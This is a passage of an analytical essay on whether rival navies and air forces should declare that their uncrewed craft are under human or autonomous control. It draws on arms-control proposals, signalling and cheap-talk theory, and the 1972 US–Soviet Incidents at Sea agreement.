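# Declaring human or autonomous control when rival military forces meet

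## What would be declared, and the case for declaring it

Navies and air forces now operate large numbers of uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft. People steer some from a distance and software steers others, and a rival who meets one often cannot tell which. Since about 2020 a small group of mostly American analysts has proposed that militaries tell each other. A craft might show who or what is in control with paint, lights or a radio broadcast (a marking), or one command might send word to another. A declaration is any such statement to a rival about who or what is deciding, made before, during or after an encounter. Declarations are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although neither side meant it to. The analysts' usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their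 ships and aircraft behaved when they met.

In a hypothetical encounter, a destroyer is lying in disputed water at night when a rival navy's uncrewed boat, about twelve metres long, turns towards it from six nautical miles away at thirty knots, which gives the captain twelve minutes before it arrives. The captain can see the boat's course, its speed and perhaps a weapon mount, but not who or what is controlling it. An operator ashore may be steering it at the ship under orders, or showing off without orders. Software may be running a shadowing pattern that its designers thought harmless. Or the boat may have lost its radio link and be heading home on a course that happens to pass through the destroyer's position.

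During those twelve minutes, a captain who believes the boat is full of explosive will probably fire whether a person or software controls it, because it is equally dangerous. Knowing which is in control does help the captain predict whether a radio call or a warning shot will have any effect. It helps the captain's government more, because the government must later decide whether the incident was a deliberate probe or a fault, and the two call for different replies.

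### Who is deciding, function by function

A craft is remotely operated when a person elsewhere steers it or fires its weapons over a communication link. It is autonomous when its program selects its actions, within set conditions, without a person intervening. A supervised craft acts autonomously while a person watches and can override it.

The US Defense Department applies a test of this sort to weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande discuss in *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The test depends on what people do after switching the weapon on, not on what it is made of. Still, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree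 on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive covers the choice and attack of targets. An encounter at sea involves steering as well, and the two need not go together. The invented boat might run like this over a single night:

| Stage | Steering | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Open water, link working | Autonomous | Switched off |
| Near other ships, link working | Supervised | Remotely operated |
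| After the link fails | Autonomous, returning to base | Nobody can fire it |

No single label fits that boat. Its steering is autonomous for most of the night, but its weapon never is, and the weapon is remotely operated for a few hours. The last row describes a lost link, when the boat's communication with its operators is cut. This can happen without anyone deciding it should, because a jammer or a bad antenna is enough to cause it. Another navy could also set the same boat to return fire on its own once the link fails, with no visible difference. A declaration should therefore give a control mode for each function, stating who or what decides about steering and about weapons, and what happens to both when the link is lost.

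### The proposals of 2021 and 2023

Diplomats have a name for steps of this kind. A confidence-building measure is a notification, a rule of conduct, an inspection or something similar that aims to prevent unintended conflict without limiting weapons as such. The idea grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow wanted any war between them to come from a decision and not a mistake. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and a European security conference in Helsinki made the category formal in 1975. Marie-France Desjardins, whose classification later authors have adopted, sorts the measures into four types:

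- information-sharing and communication
- inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
- limits on the readiness and operations of forces

Declaring whether a human or an autonomous system is in control is a way of sharing information. If both sides agree on when to make the declaration, it also becomes a rule of the road. If either side wants proof, it will need something like an inspection.

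*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, made the fullest early case for declarations. Horowitz is a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon's office for emerging-capabilities policy, and Scharre is at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published the paper. Their case starts with uncertainty about intent. If an autonomous craft fires on another country's forces, that country has to guess whether the owner's political leaders meant it as a signal or whether it was an accident. Horowitz and Scharre concede that the problem is old, since no government controls its sailors and pilots perfectly and rivals have always had to wonder whether a dangerous manoeuvre was policy. With software, the craft may also work exactly as designed and still do something no person intended, because nobody foresaw the situation.

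They contrast this with a human officer, who can take an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and work out what it requires in a given situation. In 2021 they thought that no AI system could follow guidance that broad. That claim is now dated, since general-purpose AI models accept loosely worded goals, but the argument does not depend on it. A rival cannot see the instructions in either case, so it cannot tell a craft that misread them from one that obeyed.

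Militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can keep working after it loses its communications link. Another worry is that leaders who decide to stop a clash may then be unable to recall the craft. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace treaty had not yet reached them.

Their main remedy is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", chiefly for the air and the sea. States would agree on how autonomous craft behave near other forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and set up consultation between militaries, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the parties would probably have to write it down so that each knew what to expect. Besides the 1972 agreement, they cite maritime prize law, which developed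 from the twelfth century for warships and privateers operating beyond the reach of instructions. It governed which ships a captain could attack, how ships marked themselves and what became of the crews. It also shows how such rules can fail, because submarines in the First World War could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

Much of this agreement would work without a declaration of control mode. An outsider cannot inspect a craft's programming, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, but can watch what the craft does. A rule about minimum distance applies to the invented boat whether a human or a computer is steering it, and the destroyer's captain can see a breach on radar. The same goes for their fallback, a unilateral announcement along the lines of "if you fire at our autonomous ship, it will fire back". If every navy said that,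 and none of their craft fired first, the result could be stable. A rival would learn from such an announcement how the craft will behave, which may be more useful at six miles than knowing whether a human controls it.

The proposal that does depend on control mode is marking, in which militaries would show each system's level of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. They acknowledge the weakness of the idea, which is that a navy can choose whether to display a marking and what it shows, whereas the pilot's missiles are visibly there. Rivals will therefore believe a marking only if navies have strong reasons to be truthful and few to deceive.

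Their other doubt is whether people would understand the signal. "Levels of autonomy" are murky, especially for systems with several modes, and people have had accidents with automated systems because they misunderstood the machine they were operating. A foreign observer would know even less about the machine. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as ambiguity, or more so. For example, the invented boat might carry a lamp that means "a person controls the weapon". The captain could take it to mean that a person is steering, conclude that the approach is deliberate, and fire. The lamp would be accurate, but without it the captain might have allowed for a fault and waited. Given such doubts, it is unsurprising that they call their measures preliminary concepts for discussion and decline to advocate any of them.

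Horowitz (2026) returns to the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, with the same reservations. He accepts that some uncertainty about a system's level of autonomy will always remain, because nobody can observe autonomy directly, and adds that with software it is hard to signal that an accident really was an accident. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also warns that disclosure might reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable and so more effective.

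Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, brought the idea to a wider readership in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), which focuses on what happens after an incident. Kahn argues that military procedures were made for decisions people take on the spot or at least in real time, so states have no protocol for accidents involving autonomous systems. An Autonomous Incidents Agreement would give them one, including ways to step back from a conflict neither side wants. Kahn thought the time was right because the technology had become useful to armed forces but its eventual form could still be influenced. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler raise the same worry in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), asking what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. They hope talks would help the United States and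 China tell accidents from intended uses.

Kahn's article opens with an incident that fits the argument badly. In March 2023 Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea until one of them clipped its propeller. Americans controlled the Reaper throughout and decided to crash it. A declaration of human control would have been true but would have changed nothing, because the problem was the Russian pilots' conduct. The incident does reveal a gap in the rules, since the Russian manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). Extending the old rules to uncrewed craft could close that gap without any declaration about autonomy.

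This literature is small, and its authors are closely connected. Horowitz and Kahn have written several papers together, and CNAS has published much of the rest. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a charity's $100,000 grant to CNAS for a study of whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. It reports that one participant at a project workshop believed people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than had ever been spent on them before. Agreement among the published proposals is therefore weak evidence for them, because they amount to something like one argument that a few people have developed over several years.

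### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the boat's software finds a target and asks for permission to attack, and the operator presses "yes", as on every earlier occasion. By the usual definitions a person fires the weapon, and under the American wording pressing "yes" is an intervention, so the weapon is not autonomous. A navy could honestly declare "human control". But the rival wants to know whether somebody meant the attack, and a habitual "yes" is weak evidence of that. Horowitz describes the underlying habit, automation bias, in which people who overrate a machine become less likely to look for its errors. His research with Kahn found it more likely among people with little knowledge or experience of AI. The same "human control" label would also cover Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer who in 1983 saw his early-warning system report an American nuclear attack and told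 his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

A craft may also be following orders from hours ago. A commander drew the patrol area, chose the kind of target and wrote the conditions for attack, and nobody has intervened since. This is autonomy by definition, and some weapons that work this way are already in service. Tom Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), points to the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air and finds its own target, and to the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Both can select or discriminate among targets with their own sensors, and Shugart thinks they probably meet some parties' definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. Yet human intention may be much clearer here than with the operator who approves everything. A rival who takes "autonomous" to mean that nobody intended the action would then wrongly see the operator's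 actions as the more deliberate. The rival also cannot know whether the commander would still give the same orders. To help with that, the label would need to state the last time a person could have changed the instructions.

A swarm under one supervisor is even harder to classify. If one person watches forty boats and needs ten seconds to look at each, a full round takes six minutes and forty seconds. During a boat's twelve-minute approach to the destroyer, the supervisor would check it once or twice, if nothing else demanded attention. Declaring the swarm "supervised" would be accurate but would give the destroyer almost no information about how closely a human is watching that boat. The decision to attack may not even be made on board. Bondar and Mande argue that in modern war the lethal choice is moving into the software that fuses sensor data and assigns craft to targets, and they want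 the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software as well as the munition. If they are right, a marking on the hull would describe the boat and not the software where the lethal choice is made.

A declaration that covered all of these would have to state the control mode of each function, the time of the last human intervention, the number of craft per supervisor and what the craft do after losing their link. Two commands could exchange that much in a message, but no arrangement of lamps could convey it.

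### How far fielded systems have moved

Most drones in combat in 2026 still depend on people. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that a single small strike drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine there, but they write that no one has fielded full autonomy, in which a craft receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method. They say Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" has a different meaning in each, and a shared label would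 run into the same kind of problem.

War pushes uncrewed craft toward autonomy, because a remotely operated craft is useless without its link and an enemy attacks links first. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues for fully autonomous weapons because communications may be impossible in a war over the island. Shugart expects China and the United States to attack each other's communications, so that a growing share of uncrewed craft becomes autonomous, and he doubts that either side's self-restraint would last once large-scale fighting starts. He adds that autonomous weapons will be essentially indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones, because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. The jamming that pushes a craft into autonomous mode may also block its radio declaration, and its owners, having lost contact, may no longer know what it is doing.

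The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which Congress still has to legislate. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its approved mission covers "unmanned capabilities" in general, so the word "autonomous" in its title includes many craft that people will steer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon ninety days to update Directive 3000.09, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

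Nearly all of this evidence comes from a land war or from plans. We can infer much less from it about the craft that two navies at peace deploy near each other, and nobody has published a count of those craft by control mode.

### Whether any state makes such declarations

No state appears to have made a practice of telling rivals whether its craft are under human or autonomous control. In spring 2026, Horowitz still described an autonomous incidents agreement as something countries could negotiate. Two commands may have exchanged such messages in private, but none of the advocates cites an example, even though one would strengthen their case.

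States have instead signed general principles. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 55 to 60 countries now back it, depending on the count. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a text on the same subject at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the following summit only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The United States and China, whose forces most worry the analysts, did not join, as the title of Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* states. Talks at the United Nations widened in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook,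 describes the secretary-general's first report on military AI and the spread of discussions on autonomous weapons from Geneva to New York. Even if every country signed the general principles, the destroyer's captain could not learn from them whether a human was controlling the boat.

The closest thing to a declared control mode concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use them. The declaration covers only that decision, for every craft at once. It took a year of diplomacy, and in May 2026 Stokes and Remler were still urging the two governments to have their experts work out what it means in practice.

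## When a rival has reason to believe a declaration

A navy whose boat has just alarmed the crew of a rival's destroyer can blame a software fault whether or not there was one. The rival knows that a false claim would be as easy to make as a true one. Since the 1970s economists, and later political scientists, have studied when a listener should believe such a claim. They mostly had hiring and bargaining in mind, but little of their reasoning depends on those settings.

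### Messages that cost nothing

Theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something a receiver does not, when the receiver's decision affects them both. Unless the two want the same thing, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when their preferences are more alike.

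Suppose a government knows how far a person's orders explain what its boat did, on a scale from 0 (all software) to 1 (all orders). The rival starts out thinking every value equally likely and wants an accurate estimate, but the government wants the estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. The rival can't rely on exact reports, because the government would understate them. It can still believe two coarse messages, "mostly software" for values below 0.7 and "mostly ordered" for values above it. The rival answers the first with an estimate of 0.35 and the second with 0.85. If the true value is exactly 0.7, the government wants an estimate of 0.6, and since both answers miss that by 0.25, it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better with the first message when the value is below 0.7 and with the second when the value is above it. If the government wants the estimate to be at least 0.25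 too low, the rival learns nothing even from coarse messages.

Rival navies both want to avoid an accidental war, so each may have some reason to believe what the other says. But after an incident they usually talk about who is to blame, and their interests on that question are opposed.

Governments can also check some of each other's statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes both cheap talk models, in which a sender can lie freely, and models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In the second kind, a rival assumes the worst of a navy that withholds its records, because a navy with clean records would release them. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a sender who can misreport freely on one channel but only at some disadvantage on another. A government is in roughly that position after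 an incident, since it can say anything in a press statement but would find it harder to fake its engineering logs.

### Signals that cost a liar more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer can learn anything from an applicant's schooling. In his example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker one half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who bought 1.5 units would be left with 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would earn without them, while a stronger worker would be left with 1.25 and so buys them. Because education costs weaker workers more, only the stronger ones buy it, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity even if it taught nobody anything.

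A lamp or a stripe of paint gives a rival little reason to believe a declaration, since a lying navy can display it as easily as an honest one. Spence also separates signals, which the sender can change, from indices, which the sender cannot. There are few indices of control mode because software sets it. One possible index is an uncrewed boat's ability to keep steering around obstacles while a rival jams every frequency, since a remote operator could hardly be controlling it.

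Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the argument to states and described two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they commit so publicly that audiences at home will punish them for backing down. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that allows for this.

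A government that blames software could send a sunk-cost signal by grounding every boat of that type for three months. If the fault is real, the boats need repair anyway, so the government might lose an extra 1 unit of value by grounding them. If it ordered the approach, it would lose a season of probing, which might be worth 3 units. If being believed is worth 2 units in either case, only a government with a real fault would ground its boats, and the rival could tell the two apart. Slantchev's objection is a reason for some caution, because a navy with plenty of other boats might lose little from the grounding and do it even after ordering the approach.

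A declaration ties a government's hands best when it is made before an encounter. A government that has announced that "a person controls every weapon on our boats at all times" cannot later blame the software for a shot without admitting that the announcement was wrong. An explanation offered only afterwards does not bind the government in this way. On this reasoning, a rival should give more weight to a navy's earlier declaration than to its explanation after a collision.

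### Two lies

The more obvious lie is to blame a deliberate probe on a machine fault. A government could send a boat at a rival's ship to see how the ship reacts, then escape blame by apologising for a glitch.

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet with several politicians on board, and Moscow suggests that the automatic targeting malfunctioned, which nobody can verify. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Washington does not want a war with Russia, and the claim gives it a reason to call for inspections instead, because a malfunction would leave no one to blame and so no one to attack.

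On this account, the claim can be useful even if it is false and the rival's government doesn't believe it. Suppose Washington would lose 1 by striking but 3 with its own public by doing nothing, so it strikes. If the claim of a fault reduces the public loss from doing nothing to zero, Washington holds back, whatever its intelligence services think of the claim. The domestic audiences Fearon describes can constrain a leader, but they can also lift that constraint if they accept an excuse. Leys adds that leaders may still hold the system's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility.

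Leys's scenario is about a single crisis, in which an excuse seems helpful because it lets a frightened government back down. The same excuse also lets an aggressive government try again next month, so its benefit is much less clear for navies that meet every week.

The other lie is to claim that a human is in control when software is. A navy might tell it to protect a craft that nobody is watching, because the claim suggests that somebody will notice interference and perhaps respond. If rivals know that software steers a boat, they may bait it by repeatedly crossing its bow to learn how it reacts, or by luring it into their waters. They may also jam or seize it. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

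Falsely declaring that a human controls an autonomous boat could easily backfire as protection against jamming. Jamming stops a remotely operated boat more reliably than an autonomous one, so a rival who believes the lie has more reason to jam. The lie also exposes the owner to blame. If the boat rams a patrol vessel because of a bad sensor, the owner has already ruled out the innocent explanation. A declaration of human control is therefore somewhat more believable than a claim that a fault occurred, since only the first can be held against the speaker. It is still not fully believable, because a government might rather claim a collision as policy than admit that it had lost control of its own boat.

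### What a false "fault" message does to a captain's decision

In a variation on the destroyer example, the uncrewed boat turns away at 300 metres. The captain is no longer in immediate danger and can disable the boat as it leaves (a firm response) or let it go (restraint). Judging from experience in these waters, there is a 70% chance that the approach was a probe and a 30% chance that it was a fault. If it was a probe, a firm response is worth +4 because it discourages probing. If it was a fault, a firm response is worth −6 because the captain has disabled another navy's boat and started a quarrel that neither side wanted. Restraint is worth 0 in either case. All these numbers are invented.

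With no message, the captain believes there is a 70% chance that the incident was a probe. A firm response gains 4 if it was a probe and loses 6 if it wasn't, so it is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1 on average, and the captain disables the boat. For any probability *p* that it was a probe, the average is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, which is above zero only when *p* is above 60%.

Now the other navy sends the message "software fault". If navies with a real fault always send it and a share *q* of probers send it too, the captain's belief that this was a probe becomes 0.7*q* / (0.7*q* + 0.3).

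| Share of probers who also send "fault" | Captain's belief that it was a probe | Average value of a firm response | Captain's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −6.0 | Restraint |
| 25% | 37% | −2.3 | Restraint |
| 50% | 54% | −0.6 | Restraint |
| 64% | 60% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 65% | +0.5 | Firm |
| 100% | 70% | +1.0 | Firm |

The message restores restraint only if fewer than about 64% of probers send it, so the captain can benefit even when many probers lie. If half of them lie, the other half, who make up 35% of all encounters, reveal themselves by staying silent. Firm responses to them are worth an average of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 per encounter, compared with 1.0 when nobody sends messages.

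Without a penalty, though, the share will not stay at half. Every prober will send the message, because sending it saves a boat that would otherwise be lost. The captain is then back at 70% and disables the boat whether or not it sends the message, so the probers gain nothing by lying. The navies with real faults and the captain are both worse off than if probers told the truth, because nobody believes the navies and the captain keeps disabling boats that had only malfunctioned.

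The standard also tightens as suspicion grows. If the captain starts out 80% sure that the approach is a probe, a "fault" message works only if fewer than 38% of probers would lie. At 90%, the limit is about 17%. Below 60%, the captain holds back even without a message. So a bare "fault" message helps in a fairly narrow range, between navies that suspect each other, but not too much. Real captains do not do this arithmetic, and how officers respond to such messages would have to be tested in exercises.

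### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a successful lie gains a prober 2, and the rival can impose a penalty of 10 if it finds out. The prober keeps the 2 either way, because the encounter is over by then. A 20% chance of being caught means an average penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which cancels the gain. The required chance of detection is the gain divided by the penalty. If a crisis raises the gain to 6, the required chance rises to 60%. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of only 4, it is 50%.

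Checks don't have to deter every prober. In the captain's example, deterring 36 in every 100 is enough. Some probers gain less from lying than others, and a 10% chance of exposure deters anyone whose gain is below 1. Patchy checking might therefore deter many probers, as long as it seldom accuses honest navies. If the rival judged one in five true fault messages to be lies, honest navies would lose on average everything they gained by sending them, and would stop. The checks have to catch liars far more often than they misjudge honest navies, which is Spence's condition again, with the chance of punishment in place of the cost of schooling.

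### Rules that enforce themselves

No court fines navies for lying, so the penalty of 10 has to come from lost reputation. Spence pointed out that job applicants need costly signals partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, but navies meet for decades and can build one. If a rival catches one lie and then ignores the navy's next five true "fault" messages, each worth 2, the liar loses 10. The loss is smaller for a navy whose boats seldom break down, or for a government that expects to be at war by the summer, because they expect to need fewer of those messages.

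Horowitz and Scharre argue in their CNAS paper that ideal rules for autonomous craft would be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would harm its own interests by breaking them. One of their examples from the laws of war is perfidy, which means attacking while using a protection the enemy has promised to respect, such as by raising a white flag and then shooting. An army that does this teaches its enemy to fire on white flags, and its own soldiers may soon need one. Another example is giving "no quarter", or killing those who surrender, which leads opponents to fight to the end.

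A false "fault" message resembles a false white flag, since the sender of either seeks restraint in order to exploit it, but the false message is harder to detect. Soldiers who approach a white flag and come under fire know at once that they were deceived, while a captain who lets a boat go may never find out. The rule against perfidy enforces itself because the betrayal is visible. A rule against false control declarations could be enforced only after somebody uncovered the lie, and the punishment might fall on navies that had not lied, if captains fooled by one country stopped believing all of them.

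Maritime prize law failed for a different reason. It required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. Cruisers could do this with little risk, but submarines had to surface, which was dangerous. Britain increased the danger in the First World War by sending out armed ships disguised as merchantmen. Submarines could sink a great many ships by breaking a law that had become dangerous to obey. Horowitz and Scharre add that the rules failed to adapt.

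The equivalent today would be a rule that made a hidden craft reveal itself. In peacetime, a patrol boat that is already on everyone's radar gives away almost nothing by broadcasting that software is steering, but an underwater craft that depends on silence gives away its position. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports that Chinese military writers discuss "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons wait at critical places until someone activates them to attack. No navy would fit such a weapon with a beacon. A declaration rule has a better chance of working if it covers only craft that are not trying to hide, and if nobody relies on it once a war has started.

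### When a navy wants its rival to worry

A declaration of autonomy can also be a threat. In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) argues that nobody believes a government that threatens to start a ruinous war over something small, but they may believe one that threatens to create a risk of war it does not fully control. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, one side values a blockade at 5, and the other values getting through it at 2. The blockader cannot credibly threaten certain war, because it would lose far more than the blockade is worth to it. But a 3% chance of war is an expected loss of 3 for each side, which is less than the blockade is worth to the blockader and more than getting through is worth to the other side.

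Autonomous craft suit this kind of threat fairly well. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, notes that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, because humans no longer decide whether to fire once the rival crosses a line. In his example of a naval blockade, the defender's craft are set to attack anything that comes too close. The outcome depends on whether the craft will do so reliably and whether the approaching force has understood the threat.

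| Craft act reliably at the line | Rival believes it | Name in Sacks's scheme | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tripwire deterrence | The most stable case |
| No | Yes | Tripwire bluff | Stable until the rival finds out |
| Yes | No | Single-side uncertainty | The rival has to guess |
| No | No | Brinkmanship deterrence | Both sides have to guess |

Sacks concludes that a defender should test such weapons openly so that rivals can see they work. The argument is theoretical, not based on cases, and its purpose is deterrence. A navy could follow this advice fully and have a blockade that it describes truthfully and rivals understand well, but that is still very dangerous to approach by mistake.

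Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a state could credibly claim to have built a "dead hand", a system that would start a war in certain circumstances and that no leader could stop. Leys uses the example of robot sentries on the border between North and South Korea to examine what credibility would require. To persuade South Korea that Washington would not call the sentries off, the United States would have to program them to cut all contact with their commanders as soon as they decided to strike. A glitch or a large North Korean exercise could then start a war.

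A declaration of autonomy is believable as a threat when the craft has no communications link to its owner and can't be recalled. Proposals for declarations treat these same features as the danger. Any method that lets a rival confirm that software is in control helps governments that mean the declaration as a threat as well as those that mean it as reassurance. An agreement could partly address this by pairing each declaration with a statement of how, and how quickly, the owner can recall the craft.

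Even an honest answer about whether weapons can be called off can do damage. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China agree to a ceasefire after a short war in which each has destroyed much of the other's satellite communications. An American submersible that has not received word of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans admit that they cannot call off their submersibles until they restore the satellites, and China leaves the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only alongside a believable promise to stop, which the United States cannot make in this scenario.

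A government may declare autonomy simply to disown in advance whatever its machines do. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, call the general problem "opaque accountability". When machines act without human oversight, there is a "moral buffer" between commanders and the results, and the threat of legal punishment weakens. They want states to specify how responsibility under international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system.

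For declarations, this could be a single clause making a state equally responsible for its craft however they are controlled. The clause would narrow Leys's off-ramp, since there would always be someone to blame, though a fault could still be a reason for compensation instead of retaliation. It would also make lying less attractive. If it cut the value of a false "fault" message from 2 to 1, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to remove the gain.

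## The US–Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1989

A navy has reason to protect its reputation with a rival only if the two expect to keep meeting. American and Soviet forces met daily for much of the Cold War. In 1972 their navies agreed on rules for those meetings, and the rules stayed in force through several periods of bad relations between the two governments. The rules dealt with how captains and pilots behaved, because people controlled practically every ship and aircraft involved and both sides knew it. How far the rules can serve as a model for uncrewed craft depends on how much of their success came from that human control and both sides' knowledge of it.

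### Collisions and mock attacks

Until about 1960 most of the dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the edge of the Soviet Union and sometimes inside it, and Soviet forces attacked them. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite an estimate that the United States lost over 200 airmen in these incidents. David Winkler, a former naval officer who became the leading historian of the 1972 agreement, writes in his doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, that diplomats exchanged protest notes and took their complaints to the United Nations, with mixed results.

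In the 1960s the danger moved to the sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler traces this to the growth of the Soviet navy under Admiral Sergei Gorshkov after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet ships now sailed far from home, and their intelligence vessels followed American fleets. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists low, close passes by aircraft, ships "shouldering" (deliberately bumping) one another, and mock attacks from the sea and air.

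Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was trying to keep them away from the aircraft carrier Hornet during flight operations. Pedrozo dates this to 1968, although it is usually dated to May 1967. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes at the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on the next one, killing its whole crew.

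A captain who sees a bomber lining up on the ship has much the same problem as the destroyer captain facing the uncrewed boat, because a rehearsal and an attack look alike until the weapon drops. The negotiators banned simulated attacks instead of asking pilots to announce that they were only practising, so captains did not have to rely on what a pilot told them. The drawback is that a captain who sees an attack run after the ban has more reason to think it is real.

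### The rules of 1972

The United States proposed talks in spring 1968, shortly before the bomber crashed, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev.

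Article II commits captains to the letter and spirit of the international rules for preventing collisions. The UK Parliament's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* lists a version of these rules as in force from September 1965, so the navies' first promise was to obey rules that ships already had to follow. Pedrozo writes that the rules did not yet bind the two navies, but he bases this on the modern version, which took effect only in 1977. In his CNAS report, Shugart expects measures for uncrewed craft to have the best chance if governments build them on existing rules, as Article II did.

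The other main rules were more specific, and a captain could usually see when the other side broke one.

| Subject | What captains and pilots had to do | How the other side could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping clear | Avoid any risk of collision, and stay out of the way of formations and of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies | By eye and on radar |
| Surveillance | Follow at a safe distance without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship under watch | By eye and on radar |
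| Signals | Use the signals in the collision rules, the International Code of Signals or a jointly agreed list | The signal is missing or wrong |
| Mock attacks | Never simulate an attack, launch objects towards passing ships, light up a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over ships | By eye |
| Submarine exercises | Show a signal when exercising with a submerged submarine | Only by detecting the submarine |
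| Hazardous activity | Warn ships and aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead | Someone fires without a warning |

Submarines are the hardest case in the table, and the agreement has no rules for encounters between two of them. The United States insisted on leaving such rules out, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. A submarine that signals to a rival gives up its main advantage, concealment. Submarines had the same difficulty with prize law.

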